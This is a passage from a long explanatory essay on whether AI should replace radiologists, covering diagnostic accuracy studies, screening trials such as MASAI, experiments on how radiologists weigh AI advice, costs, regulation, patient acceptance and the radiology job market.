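| Basal cell carcinomas | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
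| Harmless moles | 37 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 33 of 50 |

The 20-point gap is too large to be due to chance. But the network had an advantage, because its training images came from the same international archive as the test images. Lynch removed every photograph of the test patients from the training data, but the network could still have learned the archive's typical cameras and lighting.

The network was more accurate overall than GPT-6 Astra, but doctors relying on its first-choice diagnosis alone would have sent home more patients with melanoma, the most dangerous of the six diagnoses. The network misclassified 17 melanomas, 14 of them as a mole or another harmless growth. GPT-6 Astra misclassified 14 of the 30 melanomas as basal cell carcinoma, a less dangerous cancer that still needs treatment. That is a serious mistake, but a doctor who acted on it would still remove or biopsy the lesion.

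GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on basal cell carcinoma is misleading because the model gave that diagnosis 75 times, though only 25 of the lesions were basal cell carcinomas. It diagnosed one melanoma as basal cell carcinoma with 95% confidence, so its confidence gave no sign of the error. In another case, both general models called a melanoma on the ear a harmless growth and said the patient could be discharged.

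### What hard-case tests and screening trials leave unmeasured

Radiology's Last Exam uses cases that separate experts from beginners, so it doesn't measure a model's accuracy on routine scans, which can matter more to the total number of errors. Suppose one scan in 100 is as hard as these cases, and a model is 26 percentage points less accurate on them than radiologists, as Gemini 3 Pro was at its best in 2025. In 1,000 scans, this would cause about three extra errors. If the model were also one point less accurate on the other 990 scans, it would make about ten extra errors on those.

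The first version of the exam also left out most of the searching that radiologists do. A CT study contains hundreds of images, and a radiologist has to find the one that matters before deciding what it shows. Readers in the exam received an image that somebody had already chosen because it showed the disease. Every case had a diagnosis, so the exam also couldn't measure how often a model would report disease in healthy people. GPT-5.4 reported disease on about 12% of normal brain scans, even when the question was neutral.

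MASAI avoided these problems by following women through routine screening, but it tested radiologists and AI together, and only for one disease. An AI reading abdominal scans without a radiologist would also have to detect problems that nobody was looking for. Trials are also slow. The women in MASAI had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, and the final results appeared in January 2026. By the time a trial's results appear, hospitals may be buying a newer version of the software. Researchers can rerun a test like RadLE within days of a model's release.

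Neither kind of study shows what would happen after radiologists stopped reading. If the software began to fail on scans that nobody read, the first sign might be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. A programme that screens 50,000 women would have about 88 interval cancers at the rate in MASAI's standard group. A 20% increase would add about 18, which is barely distinguishable from ordinary variation.

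## The arguments for and against replacing radiologists with AI

The argument over replacing radiologists long predates most of this evidence. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network pioneer who later won a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

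The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would be able to read images without human help from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice also depends on what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors order and what the law allows, and Hinton was not an expert on any of these.

Lohr (2025) reports in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that Hinton said he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Hinton now expects that within a few years, radiologists working with AI will interpret most medical images.

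Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. He proposed that AI read scans such as mammograms first and radiologists check only those it marks as abnormal, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*.

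"Replacing radiologists" can mean that AI takes over a single task, a share of the cases (such as all the mammograms that look normal), or the whole profession. At the Mayo Clinic, for example, software now measures kidney volume, which saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per scan. Katz's wording suggests replacing the whole profession, but his plan covers only a share of cases.

The case for his plan depends on five claims:

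1. AI reads these scans at least as accurately as radiologists do.
2. A human check adds too little to justify its cost.
3. Reading images is most of a radiologist's job, so handing it over saves a lot of labour.
4. The savings and the wider access to care outweigh any new errors.
5. Regulators, insurers and patients will accept it.

### Is AI accurate enough?

David Lubarsky, another hospital chief executive on Katz's panel, said the AI his hospitals use on mammograms was "actually better than human beings". He said a negative result is wrong about 3 times in 10,000 for women not at high risk.

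That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because so few women have cancer. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, a doctor who cleared everyone without looking would be wrong only 60 times. The figure is also hard to compare with other results. In MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, about 18 of every 10,000 women whose mammograms were read by two radiologists went on to develop an interval cancer. Lubarsky's AI may be much better than two radiologists, but more likely his figure is for women at lower risk or counts fewer of the cancers that appeared later.

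Lubarsky later said that others had misrepresented him. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* reports that he meant AI is right 99.97% of the time, "as good as a radiologist", for low-risk patients with "an essentially negative scan". But a hospital doesn't know that a scan is negative until a person or an AI has read it.

A study at the University of California, Los Angeles, supports a more modest version of the claim. It tested AI on more than 30,000 past mammography examinations. When AI judged an examination clear, it was about as reliable as radiologists, but it raised more false alarms (Imaging Technology News, 2025). Under Katz's plan, radiologists would have to deal with those false alarms.

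The trials support a smaller change than the one Katz wants. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) cites a British trial in which replacing the second of two human readers with AI cut human reading by 46% with equivalent results. In that trial and in MASAI, a radiologist remained responsible for every case. In *AI Reads First* (2026), the surgeon Robin Blackstone uses MASAI to argue that AI reads mammograms better than two humans do, but MASAI did not test AI alone.

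A system that works well in one hospital may also do worse in another. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on other hospitals' data, for instance because the scanners differ. Of the models from 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told her about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Mousa also objects that most products look for a single finding, but this objection has weakened since she wrote in 2025, because RADAR, the abdominal CT model described earlier, looks for 146 findings.

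Katz's first claim is therefore plausible for clearing screening mammograms, if the hospital tests the software on its own patients, but much less certain for scans in general.

### Does a human check add enough?

The best evidence on this comes from the study of 227 radiologists that Pranav Rajpurkar described, which he ran with three economists. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the study.

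The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They saw each X-ray by itself, with an AI system's estimate of the probability of disease, with the patient's history, or with both. They gave their own probability for each finding and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

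The AI, which saw only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' answers about 18% closer to the AI's and slowed the radiologists by about 4%, but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%, so radiologists have useful information that this AI lacked.

#### How radiologists misused good advice

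To explain why confident AI advice helped and uncertain advice hurt, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own. Written in terms of odds, it is roughly:

final odds = (radiologist's own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common the AI's result is among people with the disease than among people without it. Someone who correctly combined two independent pieces of evidence would use an exponent of 1 for each.

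Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI gives a result that is ten times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. A radiologist who gave full weight to both would put the chance at 71% (odds of 10 to 4). In the fitted model, the radiologist puts it at only 35%. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. Another experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found that people give AI recommendations too little weight.

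Radiologists are right to discount the AI's estimate somewhat, because they and the AI have looked at the same X-ray and may be reacting to the same shadow. But the radiologists seemed to treat the estimate as independent evidence, which can move their own estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 60%, while the AI's estimate is 40%. If only a quarter of patients have the disease, 40% seems to be a reason for more suspicion. But if the AI usually gives a higher figure when a shadow is that visible, 40% is mildly reassuring. In 22.5% of the assessments, the AI's estimate pointed one way when taken alone and the other way when combined correctly with what the radiologist had already seen. In those assessments, AI advice made radiologists less accurate.

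The radiologists in this experiment relied too little on AI overall, while those in the experiments with planted errors often accepted wrong answers. These findings are compatible because people can underuse good advice and still follow bad advice.

#### Dividing the cases

In this experiment, when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its estimate. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists working alone did better than the AI. Agarwal and colleagues therefore argue that hospitals should usually assign a case either to AI or to a radiologist working alone, and seldom to a radiologist who can see the AI's answer.

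They worked out the best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI for one finding, airspace opacity, an area of lung that looks whiter than it should. They valued a radiologist's reading at $10 and treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should handle nearly all cases. If it costs much more, radiologists should handle about half, mostly without AI. Compared with having radiologists read everything, the most accurate division would lead to fewer errors and save $4.90 of reading time per case.

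A missed pneumonia or cancer surely costs more than $100, so the experiment supports giving AI some cases but not nearly all of them. The calculation also covers only one finding at a time. If the AI's confidence is high for thirteen findings but low for the fourteenth, a radiologist still has to open the X-ray, and the hospital saves little.

The experiment has other limits. The AI dates from 2019, the reference standard was expert opinion, and the radiologists saw 50 example cases beforehand but did not have months of practice with the tool. About 48% of them improved with AI, so training might help the rest. Newer tools may also be easier to use well. In a preliminary study by the company Aidoc, independent reviewers found clinically important discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with its AI drafts and 4.4% of those written without them, according to Imaging Technology News' *New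 Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

#### What happens in a working hospital

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large American health system through 117,063 CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The health system introduced an AI tool for these scans between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, and 12% by the second. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether they learned that the flags were usually right or stopped checking them as carefully, but its fall suggests that the underreliance in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment might not last.

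Radiologists disagreed with only 2% to 3% of the AI's clearances, but those disagreements could matter a great deal. For every 1,000 scans the AI cleared, radiologists would diagnose a clot in 20 to 30. If half of those diagnoses were right, removing the radiologist would leave 10 to 15 people with an untreated clot. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a death rate above 30% without treatment, though the rate is probably lower for the small clots that an AI tends to miss.

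Nobody knows how many of those diagnoses were right. Some of the patients had another scan within 30 days, and for 54% of them the radiologist and the AI agreed that the second scan showed no clot. Either the first diagnosis was wrong or treatment had dissolved the clot.

### Is reading images most of the job?

Radiologists often reply that they do far more than read scans. Theodora Potretzke, a Mayo Clinic radiologist, calls the radiologist "a doctor for other doctors". Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and teaching.

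How much working time AI could save radiologists depends on how much of their time they spend reading scans and how much of that reading AI takes over. If they spend 36% of their time reading scans and AI takes over 70% of that reading, they save about 25% of their time (0.36 × 0.70). If their workload then grew by a third, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before.

The result is very different for radiologists who mainly read scans. Many now work remotely and rarely meet patients or other doctors. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, which must have left little time for anything else. If reading takes 90% of a radiologist's time and AI does 70% of that reading, 63% of the working time disappears. The workload would have to grow 2.7-fold to keep everyone employed.

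The other tasks wouldn't necessarily stay with radiologists either. A surgeon who wants to discuss a scan needs someone who has looked at it, so if AI does the reading, the surgeon may consult the AI's report and another specialist instead of a radiologist. In a book written after Hinton's remark, Gans and his co-authors listed five tasks that people would still have to do, including choosing the image and overriding the machine, but left open whether radiologists or other specialists would do them.

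### Would savings and access outweigh the errors?

Katz expects "major savings" and wants more women to get breast screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital group with tight margins, told the same panel that AI reading would be "a game-changer".

Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, disputes the savings. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that he told a radiology conference in April 2026 that radiology labour accounts for less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing every radiologist would therefore save less than $92 million a year, while the system expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Katz's plan would save only part of the radiology labour cost, and the hospital would have to pay for the software.

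Brunner is right that AI can't close such a deficit, but a smaller saving can still be worthwhile. Even $20 million would pay for a lot of other care. His figures also don't cover access, which is probably the better argument for the plan.

In the earlier screening example, the AI flags 545 of 10,000 women. If radiologists read only those mammograms, they could cover about 18 times as many women with the same number of readings, though flagged scans would take longer than average to read. For women who would otherwise get no screening, an AI that finds 48 of 60 cancers is a large improvement. These women would still need mammography machines, staff to take the images, and doctors to do biopsies. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* puts the shortfall of radiologists in Britain at 30%, so delays are a problem in rich countries too.

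Delay and hurry also cause errors. Blackstone cites a small experiment in which five experienced radiologists missed a major finding on 6 of 60 abdominal CT scans at their normal pace and on 16 of 60 at twice that pace. An AI that is slightly worse than an unhurried radiologist may be better than an exhausted one. Blackstone uses this to criticise radiologists who want AI to do their paperwork but not their reading, since they may use the saved time to read more scans at the same error rate. Her criticism assumes that they would not use it to read each scan more carefully.

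The access argument is weaker for patients who already get a prompt reading from a radiologist. They would gain no new screening and would face the risk that AI misses something the radiologist would have found. Katz's hospitals mostly serve poorer New Yorkers, who could end up with AI alone while richer patients still have a radiologist. Mousa adds that training datasets often contain fewer scans from ethnic minorities, so the software may be less accurate for some of these patients. A hospital could reduce the unfairness by spending the savings on screening more women, but Katz's plan doesn't guarantee that.

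### Will regulators, insurers and patients accept it?

Katz acknowledges that current rules stand in the way. Mousa explains that the FDA requires makers of software that assists a doctor to show that it performs as well as products already on sale. Makers of software that works alone must also show that it will reject scans it can't handle, such as blurred ones, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

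A few products have met this standard. IDx-DR checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, and no doctor has to look at them. It is only for adults who have never been diagnosed with such damage. If the quality of a photograph is too poor, the software must stop and refer the patient to a specialist.

Europe has gone further in breast screening. In September 2026, Vara received certification in 32 countries for software that reports normal breast screens without a radiologist's direct review, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). Certification lets a company sell the product but doesn't oblige any screening programme to use it. Still, regulators no longer uniformly reject autonomous reading of mammograms.

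Payment and insurance rules also make it harder for American hospitals to replace radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Some malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. Gans considers this a real risk and not just red tape, because a faulty program can harm many more patients at once than a careless radiologist, who harms only their own.

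Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, promises to cover a clinic's losses if the software makes a mistake while being used as directed. This makes the company responsible for those mistakes, unlike disclaimers that leave responsibility with the user. A company's willingness to pay for its errors also gives hospitals better evidence of its confidence than an advertised accuracy figure does.

Patients may be harder to persuade. Radiology Business (2025) reports that only 4% of women in one survey were comfortable with AI as the sole reader of their mammograms. More might accept it if the alternative were a three-month wait, or if, as Katz proposes, a radiologist still checked every abnormal result.

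Marc Succi, a radiologist at Harvard, compares AI to autopilot in *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026). He says planes can fly themselves, but he would still choose one with two pilots. The comparison explains why people want a human backup, but it doesn't show that the backup works, because a pilot who has stopped watching the instruments offers little protection.

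These obstacles explain why AI hasn't replaced radiologists, but they don't show whether it should. Governments and insurers can change their rules, and would have good reason to if strong trials showed that AI reading alone was safe.

### Who benefits from each answer

Radiologists have an interest in keeping their work. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading would "immediately result in patient harm and death". Some harm is almost certain, but the same is true of human reading, which has an error rate of 3% to 5%. The two should be judged by which causes more harm, and Suhail gave no figures.

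The Doctors Council (2026), which includes doctors in Katz's hospitals, called on him to value "healers over algorithms". Andrew Del Gaizo, who predicts that radiologists will take on a new role instead of disappearing, is an officer of Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists.

Hospital executives, by contrast, have a financial interest in replacing radiologists. They pay the radiologists and would keep much of the savings, while patients would bear most of the risk. Suhail accuses hospitals of being happy to cut costs at patients' expense as long as it is legal, and Brunner repeated the accusation at the conference. Blackstone, who supports having AI read scans first, runs her own health company.

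These interests are a reason to look for claims that others can check. Brunner's budget figures are easy to verify. Lubarsky's error rate would be too, if his hospitals published how they counted missed cancers. Radiologists also know things about their work that executives may not, such as how often a scan makes sense only with the patient's history. Agarwal and colleagues found that this history improves accuracy, which supports the radiologists on that point.

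### What the job market shows

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% over the past decade. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open positions, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. At the Mayo Clinic, the radiology staff has grown by 55% since Hinton's remark. If medical schools and hospitals had taken his advice, the shortage would be much worse.

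Mousa says AI has not reduced demand for radiologists because the tools do worse in hospitals than on tests, regulators and insurers resist letting them work alone, and reading scans is only part of the job. She adds that when scans become faster or cheaper, doctors order more of them, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

Hospitals' switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s is a precedent. Within a year of switching, one hospital's radiologists were 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT, and results that had taken about three days came back in a day and a half. In the US, the use of imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

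Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine because theirs was one of the jobs most clearly at risk from AI. He takes the profession's survival as an encouraging sign for other workers. But radiologists have yet to face most of that risk, because American law and insurers still require a physician to read nearly every scan. The past decade therefore provides evidence mainly about what happens when AI assists radiologists, and little about what would happen if AI could read scans alone.

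The Jevons paradox also depends on the requirement that a radiologist read each scan. After the switch to digital images, each extra scan still needed a radiologist, so more scans meant more work. If AI cleared most scans alone, doctors could order twice as many, and radiologists would have to read only the extra scans that the AI flagged.

Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that radiologists' jobs won't disappear until AI can do all of their tasks. That may be true of the profession as a whole, but hospitals can cut jobs well before then. If AI saves half of radiologists' time and demand stays the same, a department with 20 radiologists needs only 10. Herpfer is also optimistic only if AI doesn't make a "quantum leap" to general intelligence. High pay and unfilled posts give hospitals more reason to automate.

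Students have to decide with this uncertainty in mind. A radiology residency lasts five or six years, so someone who starts in 2027 will finish in 2032 or 2033 and may then work for 30 years. Training too many radiologists would leave some without the careers they expected, while training too few would leave patients waiting, and a shortage is slow to correct. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Kay Wu (2026) argues that training is also needed because nobody can safely hand over a task without understanding it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

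### If radiologists rubber-stamp the AI, should they stay?

Overreliance can be an argument for replacing radiologists. If they accept every AI finding, patients get the same accuracy as they would from the AI alone, and hospitals pay for a review that changes nothing. Underreliance can support the same conclusion, since radiologists who overrule correct AI findings make the results worse. By either argument, paying radiologists to check cases the AI handles well wastes money.

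But readers in the experiments still caught some of the AI's mistakes, though fewer than they did alone. The British screening readers found a median of 39% of the cancers the AI had missed, compared with 71% when they worked without it. The table applies those rates to the 9,455 women whom the AI cleared in the screening example, 12 of whom had cancer. It assumes one minute per mammogram and uses Agarwal and colleagues' estimate that a radiologist's time costs $3.60 a minute.

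| Who checks the cleared mammograms | Missed cancers found | Reading cost per cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 of 12 | None |
| A reader as good as one working alone (71%) | 8 or 9 | About $4,000 |
| A reader who relies on AI as in the experiment (39%) | 4 or 5 | About $7,000 |
| A reader who has almost stopped checking | 1 | About $34,000 |

Blackstone cites American treatment costs of about $97,000 over two years for breast cancer found at stage I or II and $183,000 at stage IV. Most of these missed cancers would not reach stage IV before someone found them, so the average saving from finding one earlier is well below the $86,000 difference. Still, even the weakened check could save enough on treatment to cover the cost of the reading, without counting the value of the woman's life.

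The largest omission is false alarms. A reader who wrongly recalled 2% of the healthy women would call back 189, and their extra tests could cost more than the reading. Real readers might also be closer to the last row of the table after months of correct clearances. A hospital therefore needs to know how many of the AI's misses its readers catch before it can tell whether their check is worth keeping.

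The other response to overreliance is to reorganise radiologists' work. Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue for this in an editorial described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Radiologists, Rajpurkar says, are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". The two propose three arrangements, which a hospital could combine:

- AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
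- The radiologist interprets the scan first, and AI then drafts the report.
- AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest.

The first two arrangements involve a radiologist in every scan. The third is close to Katz's plan, but Rajpurkar and Topol reject complete automation and want pilot programmes to test each arrangement.

In a Dutch analysis of past mammograms, dividing cases by the AI's certainty cut radiologists' workload by nearly 40%, according to AJMC's *Uncertainty Metrics in AI-Assisted Mammograms Screenings* (2025). But Sarah Verboom, who led the analysis, said radiologists still needed to review the results when the AI was certain.

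Her caution points to the main weakness of dividing cases this way. Leaving some scans to AI alone prevents overreliance on those scans, but it also means that no radiologist can catch the AI's confident mistakes. Rechecking a random sample would not help much. Under the Norwegian proposal, a programme that screened 50,000 women a year and had radiologists recheck a tenth of the mammograms the AI cleared would read 3,500 extra mammograms, and could expect those to include less than one of the cancers that screening now finds.

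Keeping a radiologist on every scan avoids that problem only if the radiologist actually checks the AI's results. Nina Kottler suggests watching how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. Knowable Magazine quotes her as saying that if someone accepts 99 of 100 results from a tool that is right 95% of the time, "we go talk to that rad". This would identify the most obvious rubber-stamping, but a radiologist who rejected five results in 100 could still be rejecting the wrong five. The test cases described earlier would reveal more, because they contain cancers that the AI missed.
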